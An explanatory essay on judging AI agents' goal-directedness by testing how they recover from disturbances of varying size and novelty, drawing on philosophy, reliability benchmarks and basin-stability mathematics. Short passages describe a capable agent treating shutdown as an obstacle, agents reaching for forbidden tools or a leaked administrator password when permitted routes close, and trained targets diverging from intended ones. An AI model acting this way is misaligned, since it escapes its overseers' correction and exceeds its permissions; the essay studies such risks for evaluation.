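# How verdicts on an AI agent's goal-directedness depend on the size and range of the disturbances tested

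## What it means to judge goal-directedness by disturbing a system

A system is goal-directed, in the behavioural sense, if it tends to reach the same outcome from varied starting points and despite obstacles, whatever its inner workings. Homing torpedoes, bacteria swimming towards sugar and people on their way to work all fit this description to differing degrees. Philosophers and scientists have disputed what goal-directedness is since at least the 1940s. The question has become a practical one for artificial intelligence because many AI systems now work as agents that take long series of actions with software tools, whereas older systems answered one question at a time. Anyone deciding whether to give such an agent access to a company's payments or servers needs to know which outcomes it will keep working towards when something gets in its way.

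The obvious way to test whether an AI agent is goal-directed is to disturb it and see whether it still reaches a suspected target. The target is the outcome or set of outcomes that the tester thinks the agent may be pursuing. A disturbance, also called a perturbation, is a change to the agent's situation, inputs or tools.

Watching an undisturbed agent reveals very little about whether it has a goal. *Defining optimization*, a page of a research wiki on the theory of agents, notes that one could always argue that a system was aiming at the outcome it produced. By that reasoning, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence post was seeking the post. Disturbing the system can show whether it still reaches the same outcome. If the stone is released a metre to the left, it stops somewhere else, but a thirsty dog carried a metre to the left still ends up at her water bowl.

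Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, divide philosophical work on goal-directedness into a behavioural and a mechanistic tradition. Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite, writing in the early 1950s, took the behavioural approach, looking for systems that change what they do as circumstances change and still reach the goal. Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues had focused on mechanism in 1943, arguing that goal-directed behaviour always depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's course. Testing by disturbance belongs to the behavioural tradition. It does not require access to the mechanism, which is a large part of its appeal for AI systems whose workings even their developers understand poorly.

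*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers first run standard capability tests on a language model agent. They then make controlled changes to its environment and give it tasks with more than one goal, to see whether its goal-directed behaviour generalises. They also examine the agent's internal activations for its beliefs about the environment and its multi-step plans, because they regard behaviour alone as an incomplete measure.

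### Targets, basins and pushes

A 2020 essay by Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, gives the most widely discussed definition of this kind. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states, T, from anywhere in a much larger set, B, which contains T and is called the basin of attraction. The system must also keep tending towards T when a disturbance δ shifts it partway through from state x to state x + δ.

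A ball in a bowl satisfies the definition. The target is the bottom of the bowl, and the basin is every position inside the rim. A ball released anywhere on the inner wall rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom. If someone flicks it up the wall, it comes down again, but if they flick it over the rim, it lands on the table and has no tendency to return. A cube put in the ball's place may not roll at all.

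A bottle cap and a satellite help show what the definition requires, because both fail it. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water has no fewer possible end states than starting states, and a drop that gets outside doesn't tend to return. A satellite nudged into a slightly different orbit stays in the new one.

Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom leaves the target unchanged, and may leave the basin unchanged too if one counts only the positions of the ball. But if a tester lays a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball resting against it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. The combined system therefore withstands kinds of disturbance that the ball and bowl alone do not. It also has new weak points. Cutting one wire can disable the robot, and changing one bit in its memory might make it carry the ball up to the rim.

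Flint therefore measured a system's robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb it without changing where it ends up, and by the size of the disturbance it absorbs along each. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, published in October 2021, applied the same definition and measure to patterns in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells.

Many philosophers would refuse to call the ball goal-directed. Lee and McShea describe this as the problem of overbreadth, in which a purely behavioural definition includes systems that nobody is inclined to credit with goals. Ernest Nagel, whose account dates from the 1970s, excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation. *Defining optimization* accepts that such simple systems optimize, but treats agents as the more interesting class. Flint sees a continuous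 gradient of robustness from the ball alone to the ball with a robot. Whichever term a tester prefers, returning after a push is not by itself much evidence that a system pursues a goal, because even a ball does it. Any evidence must come from how hard the pushes were and how many kinds the system overcame.

### Wanting, persistence and plasticity

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, applies a version of this idea to AI systems. Soares says an AI *wants* an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting setups and despite many kinds of obstacle. The definition doesn't require feelings or any inner likeness to human desire. He gives the example of a kitchen blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way about one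 that spat out oranges, went to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. A real example is a strong chess program, which wins whatever moves its opponent chooses. The opponent's moves are the disturbances, and checkmate is the target.

Soares uses the definition in an argument about long tasks, such as big engineering projects. These tasks run into surprises that no initial plan can cover. A system that wandered off towards something new at each surprise would never finish, so one that does finish must keep turning back towards some target, which counts as wanting under the definition. He adds that this target need not be the one the developers trained the system to pursue. Critics have replied, among other things, that a prompt can supply the goal and that changing the prompt would change the goal.

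The definition combines two requirements that philosophers had already named separately. *Persistence* is returning to course after something has pushed the system off it, and *plasticity* is reaching the target from many starting points. Lee and McShea, who trace both notions to Sommerhoff and Nagel, explain them with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because, if the noise of a passing pod of whales draws it away from the ship it is tracking, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. It is plastic because it can find a course to the ship whether it is fired from the south of the ship or from the west.

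A system can be strong in one of these properties and weak in the other. For example, a torpedo might follow a ship's sound very reliably once it has detected it, but detect it only within a kilometre. Whales would not distract the torpedo for long, but it would miss from most launch points. Lee and McShea, who devised a numerical measure for each property, concluded that the two are partly independent. A test that interrupts an agent partway through its work but never varies where it begins could therefore be misleading, even if every interruption were severe.

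### Where size enters

Soares writes of a "wide array" of setups and a "wide variety" of obstacles without saying how wide, and Flint's definition doesn't specify how large the disturbances are. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected in a LessWrong review of Flint's essay that the clause about disturbances is redundant. If a system moves to the target from every state in the basin, then a push that leaves it inside the basin only gives it another starting state from which it will reach the target. If the push takes it outside the basin, the definition doesn't require it to return. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time.

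Lee and McShea reach nearly the same conclusion by considering measurement. For their purposes, it makes no difference what pushed the torpedo off course. Persistence is its tendency to head for the ship from wherever it is now.

The objection is sound as long as the description of the state is complete and the push happens only once, but testers can seldom count on either condition. If a tester describes the ball only by its position, the basin is a set of positions, and swapping the ball for a cube changes something the description omits rather than moving the ball within the basin or out of it. Repeated pushes can also lift the ball over the rim even when each is too weak to do so alone, if they are timed so that the ball never gets back down between them. The mathematics covers both cases if the state is described fully enough. A tester with only a partial description has to consider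 them separately, and the clause about perturbations is a useful reminder to do so.

Kosoy's objection does show that "robust to perturbations" has no definite meaning until the size and kind of perturbation are specified. Any ball in a bowl rolls back after a light enough push, but a hard enough push sends it over the edge, and every real basin has an edge. Without a stated size, the phrase is true of everything that has an attractor or false of everything, depending on which perturbations the speaker has in mind.

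Suppose a ball rests at the bottom of each of two bowls, one with a rim 4 centimetres above the bottom and the other with a rim 40 centimetres above it. If a tester's hardest tap carries the ball 3 centimetres up the wall, the ball will return every time in both bowls. Repeating these taps won't tell her which bowl she is testing, but one tap strong enough to carry the ball to 10 centimetres would.

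Kosoy's further complaint concerned the kind of disturbance more than its size. On her account, an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball in a bowl has only that one bowl. She took this capacity to learn to be the essential thing that Flint's definition leaves out. To test for it, a tester must put the system into unfamiliar kinds of situations, because moving it around within a familiar one is not enough, however far it is moved.

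The *magnitude* of a disturbance is its size on a stated scale. Its *novelty* is how much it differs from someone's training and usual conditions, and this need not rise with magnitude. Suppose a woman drives to the same office every morning, and we measure disturbances in minutes of delay. Roadworks on her route delay her by two minutes, and a bridge closure delays her by fifty. The bridge closes for repairs every August, so she knows the long way round and arrives without trouble. Then one morning a keypad has replaced the attendant at the car park barrier. It would delay anyone with the code by only ten seconds, but she has never seen it before, so she gives up and works from home.

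The *tested range* is the set of kinds and magnitudes of disturbance that someone has tried. A colleague who has seen her arrive on time despite every sort of traffic delay up to fifty minutes has tested one kind of disturbance over a fair span of magnitudes. He has learned a good deal about how she handles traffic, but not much about how she would handle a four-hour delay, and nothing about how she would handle a problem with a keypad.

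The same distinctions hold for an AI agent, but its training largely determines what is familiar to it, and outsiders often do not know what the training contained. An agent may routinely handle a web page that fails to load twenty times in a row, yet stop altogether when a single button has an unexpected label.

### Two mistaken verdicts

A tester who has tried only small disturbances may wrongly call an agent goal-directed because it came back to the target every time. Her evidence doesn't show whether the agent would recover from larger disturbances, or whether it is pursuing an outcome rather than following a routine that happens to correct minor deviations. For example, an agent that retries every failed step will get past a brief fault in one of its tools. If the tester removes the tool permanently, one such agent may look for another means to the same end while another retries the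 missing tool until its time runs out, even though both would have scored perfectly on brief faults.

Or she may call the agent harmless because it never moved towards a harmful target. Soares illustrates this mistake with human evolution. Observers of early humans might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, since so much of what they did had that effect. Then humans invented contraception, and their behaviour showed that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, which had gone together with having descendants under the old conditions. Small variations in those conditions would hardly have revealed the difference. An AI agent's intended and actual targets may likewise coincide in every situation that resembles its training.

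Some obstacles also never arise in a mild test. Soares warns that a system good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. If nobody tries to shut the agent down during the test, its good conduct is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an attempt.

One set of results can lead to both mistakes. Suppose an agent completes its assigned task despite a hundred minor faults. One reader concludes that the agent is firmly set on the task and will complete it in much worse conditions, while another concludes that it has no other aim and is safe to leave alone. Testing a thousand more faults of the same size and kind would probably make both readers more confident, but it would not give either of them much better grounds for their conclusion.

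## Putting disturbances in order of size

A tester who wants to go beyond mild faults has to decide what counts as a larger one. For a ball in a bowl this is easy, because a push of ten newtons is twice a push of five. Most of what can go wrong for an AI agent has no such unit. Someone testing an agent that pays suppliers' invoices could make the payment service fail one time in ten, misspell a supplier's name, or require a manager's signature that takes three days to arrive. It isn't obvious which of these is the biggest disturbance, and the order the tester puts them in will affect what the results seem to show.

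### Five candidate scales

Distance from the usual state is the easiest scale to defend, because it can often be measured in physical units. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *LIBERO-RIG* to test models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. They kept the tasks the same and changed eleven properties of the robot's set-up, each at five levels. For example, they rotated a camera by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 25 degrees and moved the arm's base by between 1 and 15 centimetres. Anyone can repeat these disturbances, and their order of size doesn't depend on which model controls the arm.

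Disturbances measured in different units, such as degrees and centimetres, are hard to rank by size. At level three, the middle level, average success ranged from 44.8% to 93.1% depending on which property the researchers had altered, so the same level was not equally difficult across properties. The effect of an error also depended on where it entered. Completely corrupting the arm position reported to one model left its success unchanged, while an error of 2 centimetres in the controller's own estimate of that position cut the same model's success from 96% to 47%. Even on a single scale, the direction of a change can matter more than its size. Running the control loop at a quarter of its normal rate did more harm than running it at five times the normal rate.

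A tester can also make the task itself harder. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave tool-using agents tasks at four levels of complexity, from a single chain of tool calls to plans with several branches. The average length rose from 5.3 calls to 11. Testers can use this kind of scale in any domain, and it resembles a company's move from demonstrating an agent to using it for real work. But an agent that fails a longer task may lack the skill, so the failure is weak evidence about how firmly it pursues the target. Complexity can also help the agent, since the more complex tasks in this study offered a second route around a broken tool and the simplest did not.

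The rate of injected faults is popular with engineers because it is easy to adjust, but it is not the probability that an agent meets a fault during a task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the rate from 0 to 0.5 and applies it to each tool step, so an agent is more likely to meet a fault on a longer task. If each call fails independently with probability p, an agent making n calls meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, that is 19% for a task with two calls and 65% for a task with ten.

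Some runs receive no disturbance even when the test is set to apply one. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults between agents and their tools, but 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults received none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. The average task score fell by 60% across all 450 runs and by 67% when those 55 were excluded. A tester should therefore record the faults each run received as well as the setting.

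The same fault may be harder to handle in one run than in another. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) blocked a change to an airline reservation while the booking tool reported success. An agent could see the error by looking up the reservation again, but if it did so only after replying to the customer, it had already passed on the false information. Across the four faults they tested, the agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where contradicting evidence eventually appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs.

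Ordering disturbances by novelty, or how far they depart from training conditions, would be the most informative approach for many purposes, but it is also the hardest. Cui and colleagues compared two robot models of the same design, one of which had received extra training on disturbed scenes, including shifted camera views. When they moved the camera, that model succeeded 78.7% of the time and the other 59.0%. On every property absent from the extra training, the two models were within two percentage points of each other. The same camera shift was therefore more novel for one model than for the other, which a tester could not have known without knowing what each had trained on. Without that knowledge, a tester can invent tools and document formats that no training data could contain, but this mostly just separates the familiar from the invented, with few steps in between.

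The last way to order disturbances is by how much keeping to permitted means hinders the agent. Suppose the invoice agent may pay only after a manager approves, but could pay at once by using an administrator's password left in a shared folder. The tester can lengthen the wait for approval from a minute to an hour to three days. This scale is directly relevant to harmful goal pursuit, because it measures how much delay or failure an agent will accept before it breaks a rule. PropensityBench, a benchmark that offers agents forbidden tools, increases pressure in similar steps. It is hard to know what counts as a hindrance to an agent. A three-day wait may not matter to a language model unless the invoice is due tomorrow, so it is better to measure the hindrance as the chance that obeying the rules will make the agent miss its target.

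### ReliabilityBench and its chosen weights

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, made the most explicit attempt to put numbers on several of these scales at once. One number, the perturbation level ε, covers changes to the wording of the task. Each permitted edit, such as swapping in a synonym or adding an irrelevant detail, should leave the correct end state as it was. Every edit i has a weight wᵢ, and the level is the sum of the weights of the edits applied:

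ε = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[edit i applied]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the tester applied the edit and 0 if not. Gupta set levels at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The fault intensity λ, also between 0 and 1, sets the probability that a given tool call goes wrong. The remaining ingredient is repetition. The quantity passᵏ is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, which is a stricter requirement than succeeding once. Together they give what Gupta calls the reliability surface:

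R(k, ε, λ) = the average of passᵏ over tasks, with wording disturbed at level ε and tools at intensity λ

The critical threshold is the point (k\*, ε\*, λ\*) at which R drops below some acceptable level θ. Because three quantities vary, there are normally many such points, which form a boundary. For example, an agent's R might fall below 90% at ε = 0.2 with perfect tools, or at ε = 0.1 when one tool call in ten fails.

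A weighted sum depends on the weights someone chooses, and Gupta did not list his. He also describes the levels inconsistently, placing paraphrasing and mid-task corrections at level 0.3 in the definitions but at 0.2 in the experiments. If each level adds edits to those in the level below, their order is the same for any positive weights, because each added edit raises the sum. The spacing between levels is a convention, so the step from 0.1 to 0.2 need not equal the step from 0 to 0.1. Gupta's observation that performance dropped most steeply at 0.1 could therefore disappear under different weights. His statement that reliability declines faster with faults than with rewording is even weaker, because it compares slopes on two scales with unrelated units.

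Another problem with the fault scale is that the kinds of fault change along with the rate. At λ = 0.1 the injected faults are timeouts, delays and empty responses. At 0.2 they include rate limits, in which a service refuses further requests for a while, and changes in the data format. When Gupta held λ at 0.2 and injected one kind at a time, agents passed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. A drop in the pass rate between 0.1 and 0.2 could therefore come from more faults or from more disruptive ones.

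Iannillo and colleagues chose the mix in a better way. They classified 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool servers, and set the frequency of each kind of fault to match how often people had reported it. But people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on a retry, and 91.3% of the faults in the mix were permanent.

Gupta ran only 20 tasks, on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both several generations behind the models of late 2026, and he never ran the 0.3 level. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. The definitions will stay useful for longer than those figures, provided that anyone who uses them publishes the weights.

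### AgentPerturb and the damage done by small edits

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models and sorted disturbances by what was changed and how, without grading their severity. They changed the user's request, the written procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each of these four places, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or added incorrect information, which makes twelve combinations.

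Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of actions in ordinary software. Every model did each task once undisturbed and once under each of the twelve combinations.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → disturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → disturbed | Relative loss |
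|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
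| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Mean score | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best undisturbed score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when disturbances were added. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started four points lower and lost hardly anything, so choosing between them by undisturbed score would have meant picking the more fragile model. On Toolathlon, however, the two lost almost the same share of their scores, so Flash's greater fragility depends on the kind of work. Among the five models with detailed results, the most damaging kind of disturbance was changes to written procedures on APEX-Agents and information missing from the user's request on Toolathlon.

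The Toolathlon percentages call for some caution. Qwen3.8-Max completed three of 25 tasks for its clean score of 12.0, so one lucky or unlucky run would have changed its relative loss considerably.

Xu and colleagues also ranked 67 edits to the tool descriptions by how much each one altered, from rewriting a single description to removing a whole tool. They compared the effects on the success rate of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description lowered it by 21.1 percentage points, removing a tool by 5.3, and adding a fake tool by 4.3. The roughly fourfold difference is based on few tasks, since 21.1 points is a net loss of four tasks out of 19 and each of the other two figures amounts to one task.

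The direction of the result is still believable. One edit falsely described a file-reading tool as able to open only certain types of file. The tool still worked and produced no error, so nothing prompted the agent to check, whereas a missing tool is easy to notice. Xu and colleagues read through 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after completing the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never said that any value or conclusion might be wrong.

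Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3% of their tasks without any fault. It completed 30.0% when a tool failed permanently with a visible error, but only 6.8% when a tool returned one plausible, wrong answer and then worked normally. Ranking these two faults by how long they lasted would have put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

### Why the sizes must come before the results

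The size of a disturbance has to be defined separately from the damage it does. If the rewritten description counts as large only because it did so much damage, the test is circular. Suppose the invoice agent copes with 30 kinds of fault and fails on five. If the tester then labels those five "large", she can truthfully report that the agent is robust to small disturbances, but she could report the same of an agent that failed on 34 of the 35. Every agent is robust to small disturbances under this definition, so the report gives no information about any particular agent.

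*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) disturbed simulated robot tasks in seven ways and sorted 10,030 of the resulting tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how many of four chosen models completed them. Level 1 holds the tasks that all four completed, level 2 those that exactly three completed, and so on to level 5, which none completed. The paper then plots the same four models' success against these levels and describes the horizontal axis as increasing intensity. Because of how the levels were defined, the four models' average success has to fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, whatever the disturbances were.

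Tasks that earlier models failed also tended to be harder for a model that had no part in defining the levels. The robot model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) completed 90.5% of level 1 tasks and still managed 56.3% at level 5. These results don't measure the physical size of a disturbance, such as how far a camera was moved.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, avoided most of the problem by tuning the noise on one agent and testing it on others. They searched for the instructions to a noise-generating model that would most harm a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, then used those same instructions on every model. The tuning therefore partly determined the result only for the reference agent. The harm was not specific to o3, since tool noise lowered its score on one set of tasks from 0.70 to 0.57 and lowered that of Qwen3-Max in its reasoning mode from 0.87 to 0.56.

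Cui and colleagues set a good example by fixing the size of every disturbance before any run. They wrote the exact size for each episode, about 107,000 entries in all, into files that nobody could alter unnoticed. They also recorded a prediction that changes to the control rate would be mild. At a quarter of the normal rate, average success fell to 15.3%, the worst result for any property at that level. They left this condition at its original level and kept the failed prediction on record. If they had been free to renumber the levels, they could have moved this condition to the top of the scale, and the result would no longer have looked surprising.

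### Keeping the task solvable

Nearly all these benchmarks keep only disturbances that leave the goal intact and reachable. A tester who removes every copy of an invoice learns nothing about the agent from its failure to pay it. Wang and colleagues give this reason for their rule that noise may make a task harder but never impossible. Xu and colleagues had a separate language model check that each edit changed only its intended target, preserved the goal and the correct answer, left at least one way to succeed, and produced a task that would still run. If an edit removed something essential, they let the agent ask for it.

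In one of their examples, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add by subtracting one price multiple from another and multiplying the difference by the target company's earnings. The disturbance deleted the larger multiple, 17.1, from the notes of an earlier conversation. The agent could have found the figure in two places in a slide deck or asked for it. It did neither, and reported $2,097.0 million instead of the correct $5,871.6 million.

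Checking whether a disturbed task is still solvable is hard, because a failed check shows only that one particular solver failed. A single success by any solver is enough to show that the task is possible. Cui and colleagues first replayed recorded commands at the altered control rates, but the replays failed even under mild conditions because they could not adjust to what was happening. They replaced the replays with a scripted controller that rereads the arm's position at every step. A similar controller still failed to confirm that the task was solvable for 14 of 40 shifts of the robot's base, and the models under test then solved 13 of those 14.

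If the goal never changes, a test cannot distinguish an agent that pursues the stated goal from one that repeats a routine that happens to satisfy it. Fei and colleagues found that their robot models seemed surprisingly robust to rewording of the instructions because the models were ignoring them. One model's success on one group of tasks barely changed when it was given no instruction. When the team told the models to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the models generally kept reaching for the original object.

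The requirement also leaves out tasks that the agent cannot complete by any permitted means, and with them much of the behaviour that worries people about AI agents. An agent whose permitted routes are all closed can stop and say so, or look for a route it was told not to use. Zhu and colleagues kept some of these cases, in which the only available tool had permanently failed, and counted stopping gracefully as success. Most reliability work deliberately avoids such questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for instance, covers only natural variation and accidental faults, and excludes attacks and value alignment. A high score on such a benchmark therefore gives almost no evidence about what else the agent might pursue.

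### Choosing scales and end points

For the invoice agent, a tester could settle her scales in an afternoon, before running anything.

1. Write down the suspected target and the verdict the test has to support. "Pays the right supplier the right amount" calls for different disturbances from "will get invoices paid even if it has to break a rule".
2. Pick one scale with countable units that reflects what will vary in use, such as the share of payment calls that fail. Add one that departs from what the agent has probably seen in training, such as an invented invoice format. If the worry is harmful conduct, add the cost of keeping to permitted means. Two or three scales are usually enough, because the number of combinations grows quickly.
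3. Set the lower end of each scale at ordinary variation, where the agent should do about as well as it does undisturbed. If it already struggles there, the scale starts too high.
4. Set the upper end at the largest disturbance under which some solver, whether a person, a script or another agent, has been able to reach the target by permitted means. Put a few levels in between, and hold the kind of disturbance constant as its size increases.
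5. Prepare a small separate set of cases that change the goal or close every permitted route. Decide in advance what good conduct would be in each, and keep their scores apart from the rest.
6. Save the levels, any weights and a prediction for each scale in a dated file. Use a different agent for any trial runs that help to set the levels, and if a supposedly mild level turns out to be devastating, leave it where it is.

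## Running the test and reading the response curve

Once the tester has fixed her scales, she can run the invoice agent and draw a *response curve*, which plots the rate at which the agent still reaches the target against the magnitude of the disturbance. From the curve she can read the *breaking point*, the magnitude at which that rate falls below a level she has stated, such as 90%. Every point on the curve takes many runs, and mistakes in the test's design can make an agent look much sturdier or much weaker than it is.

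### Planning the runs

Each disturbed run needs to be compared with an undisturbed run that has the same task and starting state. Suppose the agent pays 70% of invoices correctly during an outage. If it normally pays 98% correctly, the outage has seriously harmed its performance, but if it normally pays 70%, the outage has done no harm. Both runs also need to use the same invoices, because otherwise the effect of a difficult batch could be mistaken for an effect of the outage.

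Language-model agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so a single pair of runs proves little. For n independent runs with a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 80%, this is about 9 percentage points for 20 runs and 4 for 100. A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence, because an agent with a true rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 runs. Runs of the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so one attempt at each of ten invoices usually gives more information than ten attempts at one.

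Two magnitudes are too few to show whether the rate declines steadily or suddenly, because a straight line fits any two points. A sensible plan starts with four or five levels on each scale, then adds more wherever the rate drops sharply. The tester notes that she added the extra levels after seeing the first results.

She also needs to know how often an agent would reach the goal by chance. Lee and McShea point out that even a random walker eventually reaches the goal on a line or an unbounded flat surface. Without a time limit, success is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness. The tester can run one agent that picks actions at random under the same limit, and another that repeats the actions from the undisturbed run. If the repeating agent does as well as the real one, the disturbance never required adjustment.

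### Recording the recovery

A success rate doesn't show whether the agent noticed a disturbance, what it did next or how long it took. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured some of this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating something in a microwave and putting it away. At a random step in the middle of a task, they moved the object the agent needed. Besides successes, they measured the *re-exploration rate*, the share of disturbed runs in which the agent went to at least one other location after the move. They also counted the steps from the move to the end of the run.

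The three agents compared were all built on the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The first had no extra training, the second was trained on expert solutions, and the third was trained on examples of exploring the house before starting the task.

| Agent | Success, undisturbed → disturbed | Relative loss | Re-exploration rate | Steps after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.5% → 45.6% | 22% | 62.8% | 11.2 |
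| Expert solutions | 78.2% → 64.8% | 17% | 69.0% | 13.0 |
| Exploring first | 87.1% → 79.5% | 9% | 80.9% | 7.3 |

The untrained agent failed in two ways that the success rate alone doesn't distinguish. In 37% of disturbed runs, it never went anywhere else after the object moved. It re-explored in 62.8% of runs but succeeded in only 45.6%, so in at least 17% it went elsewhere and still failed. The first failure looks like not noticing the move or not responding to it, and the second looks like searching badly.

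Both recovery measures have weaknesses that a tester could easily fix. Some of the "re-exploration" may be ordinary walking, since most household tasks involve walking. Taking the same count from matched undisturbed runs would show roughly how much. The step count includes runs that ended because time ran out, so if the object moves five steps before the limit and the agent never finds it, the run enters the average as a quick recovery. Timing the successful recoveries separately avoids this. Liu and colleagues also used only one magnitude, since they either moved the object or left it alone. Moving it different distances, such as to the next shelf, the next room and the far end of the house, would have given them a response curve.

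### Fast returns and wide basins

A tester with a small budget may hope that the agent which recovers best from small disturbances will also recover best from large ones. A pair of very simple systems shows how this can go wrong. Let x be a system's position, with the target at 0, and let the position change at the rate

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/w²)

The bracket is positive between −w and w, so the system moves towards 0. Outside that range the bracket is negative, so the system moves away from 0 and never comes back. The constant k sets how strongly the system moves towards the target when it is nearby, and w sets where the target's basin of attraction ends.

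System A has k = 10 and w = 1, which gives it a strong pull and a narrow basin. System B has k = 1 and w = 10, a weak pull and a wide basin. Solving the equation gives the time a system takes to get from x₀ back to a smaller distance x₁:

t = (1/2k) · ln[ x₀²(1 − x₁²/w²) / (x₁²(1 − x₀²/w²)) ]

If the tester pushes both systems to 0.5, A is back within 0.05 of the target after about 0.24 time units, and B after about 2.3. If she pushes them to 0.99, A takes 0.49 time units and B takes 3.0. A would look far better at every step if she increased the push gradually from 0.1 to 0.99. But when she pushes both to 2, B returns in 3.7 time units, while A moves away from the target and never returns.

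The usual mathematical test of stability has the same limitation. It covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the target, where x² is tiny and the equation reduces to dx/dt ≈ −kx. This approximation doesn't include the width w, so the test would rate A ten times as stable as B. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, objected to relying on this test in physics and climate science, where a system often has several stable states and a large shock can move it from a good one to a bad one.

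One of their examples is a simplified model of the Amazon. Trees draw up water and release it into the air, which brings more rain, so forest keeps growing as long as it covers more than a critical share of the land. Below that share, it dies back to savanna. Suppose the forest normally covers 80% of a region and the critical share is 30%. Loggers could clear 40% of the region and the forest would regrow. In a drier climate the critical share might be 70%, and clearing 15% of the region would destroy all of the forest. Yet the forest would recover from a very small clearing at the same speed in both climates, so the model doesn't show the slowing recovery that ecologists often treat as an early warning of collapse.

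Menck and colleagues simulated networks of oscillators that have to stay in step, as the generators in a power grid do. As they made the wiring more random, the standard measure of stability, which covers only small disturbances, improved steadily, but the networks recovered from a smaller share of large disturbances.

### Measuring the whole basin

Menck and colleagues proposed measuring *basin stability*, the probability that a system returns to its state after a random, possibly large, disturbance. To estimate it, they choose a region of possible states, start the system at T random points inside it, and count the number M that end up at the target. The estimate, M/T, has the standard error given above for a success rate, which is below 0.023 with 500 starts. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) used the same method on linked parts of the climate system. The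 method requires only the ability to start the system from many states, so a tester can use it on an AI agent without having an equation for the agent's behavior.

For pushes spread evenly between −4 and 4, A has a basin stability of 25% and B has 100%. These figures depend on both the systems and the chosen range. Between −0.5 and 0.5, both systems score 100%, and between −20 and 20, A scores 5% and B scores 50%. Menck and colleagues repeated their network calculations with a different region and found the same pattern. Any tester can run the same kind of check.

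An even spread of disturbance sizes may also be unrealistic. If nearly all of a company's outages are brief, an agent like A could serve it better than one like B, because A recovers faster and would rarely meet an outage it can't handle. Menck and colleagues suggested weighting disturbances by how likely they are. A company that did so would learn more about its ordinary losses but less about what happens in rare, severe outages.

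The time limit can reverse the result. Suppose the tester stops every run after one time unit and counts a system as recovered if it is within 0.05 of the target. B then succeeds only if it starts within about 0.14 of the target, which is 3% of the range from −4 to 4, while A still succeeds from its full 25%. With a limit of 4.5 time units, B succeeds from everywhere in the range. A tight limit can exclude systems that wander back by luck, but it also penalises slow, reliable recovery, so it's worth recording results at two or three limits.

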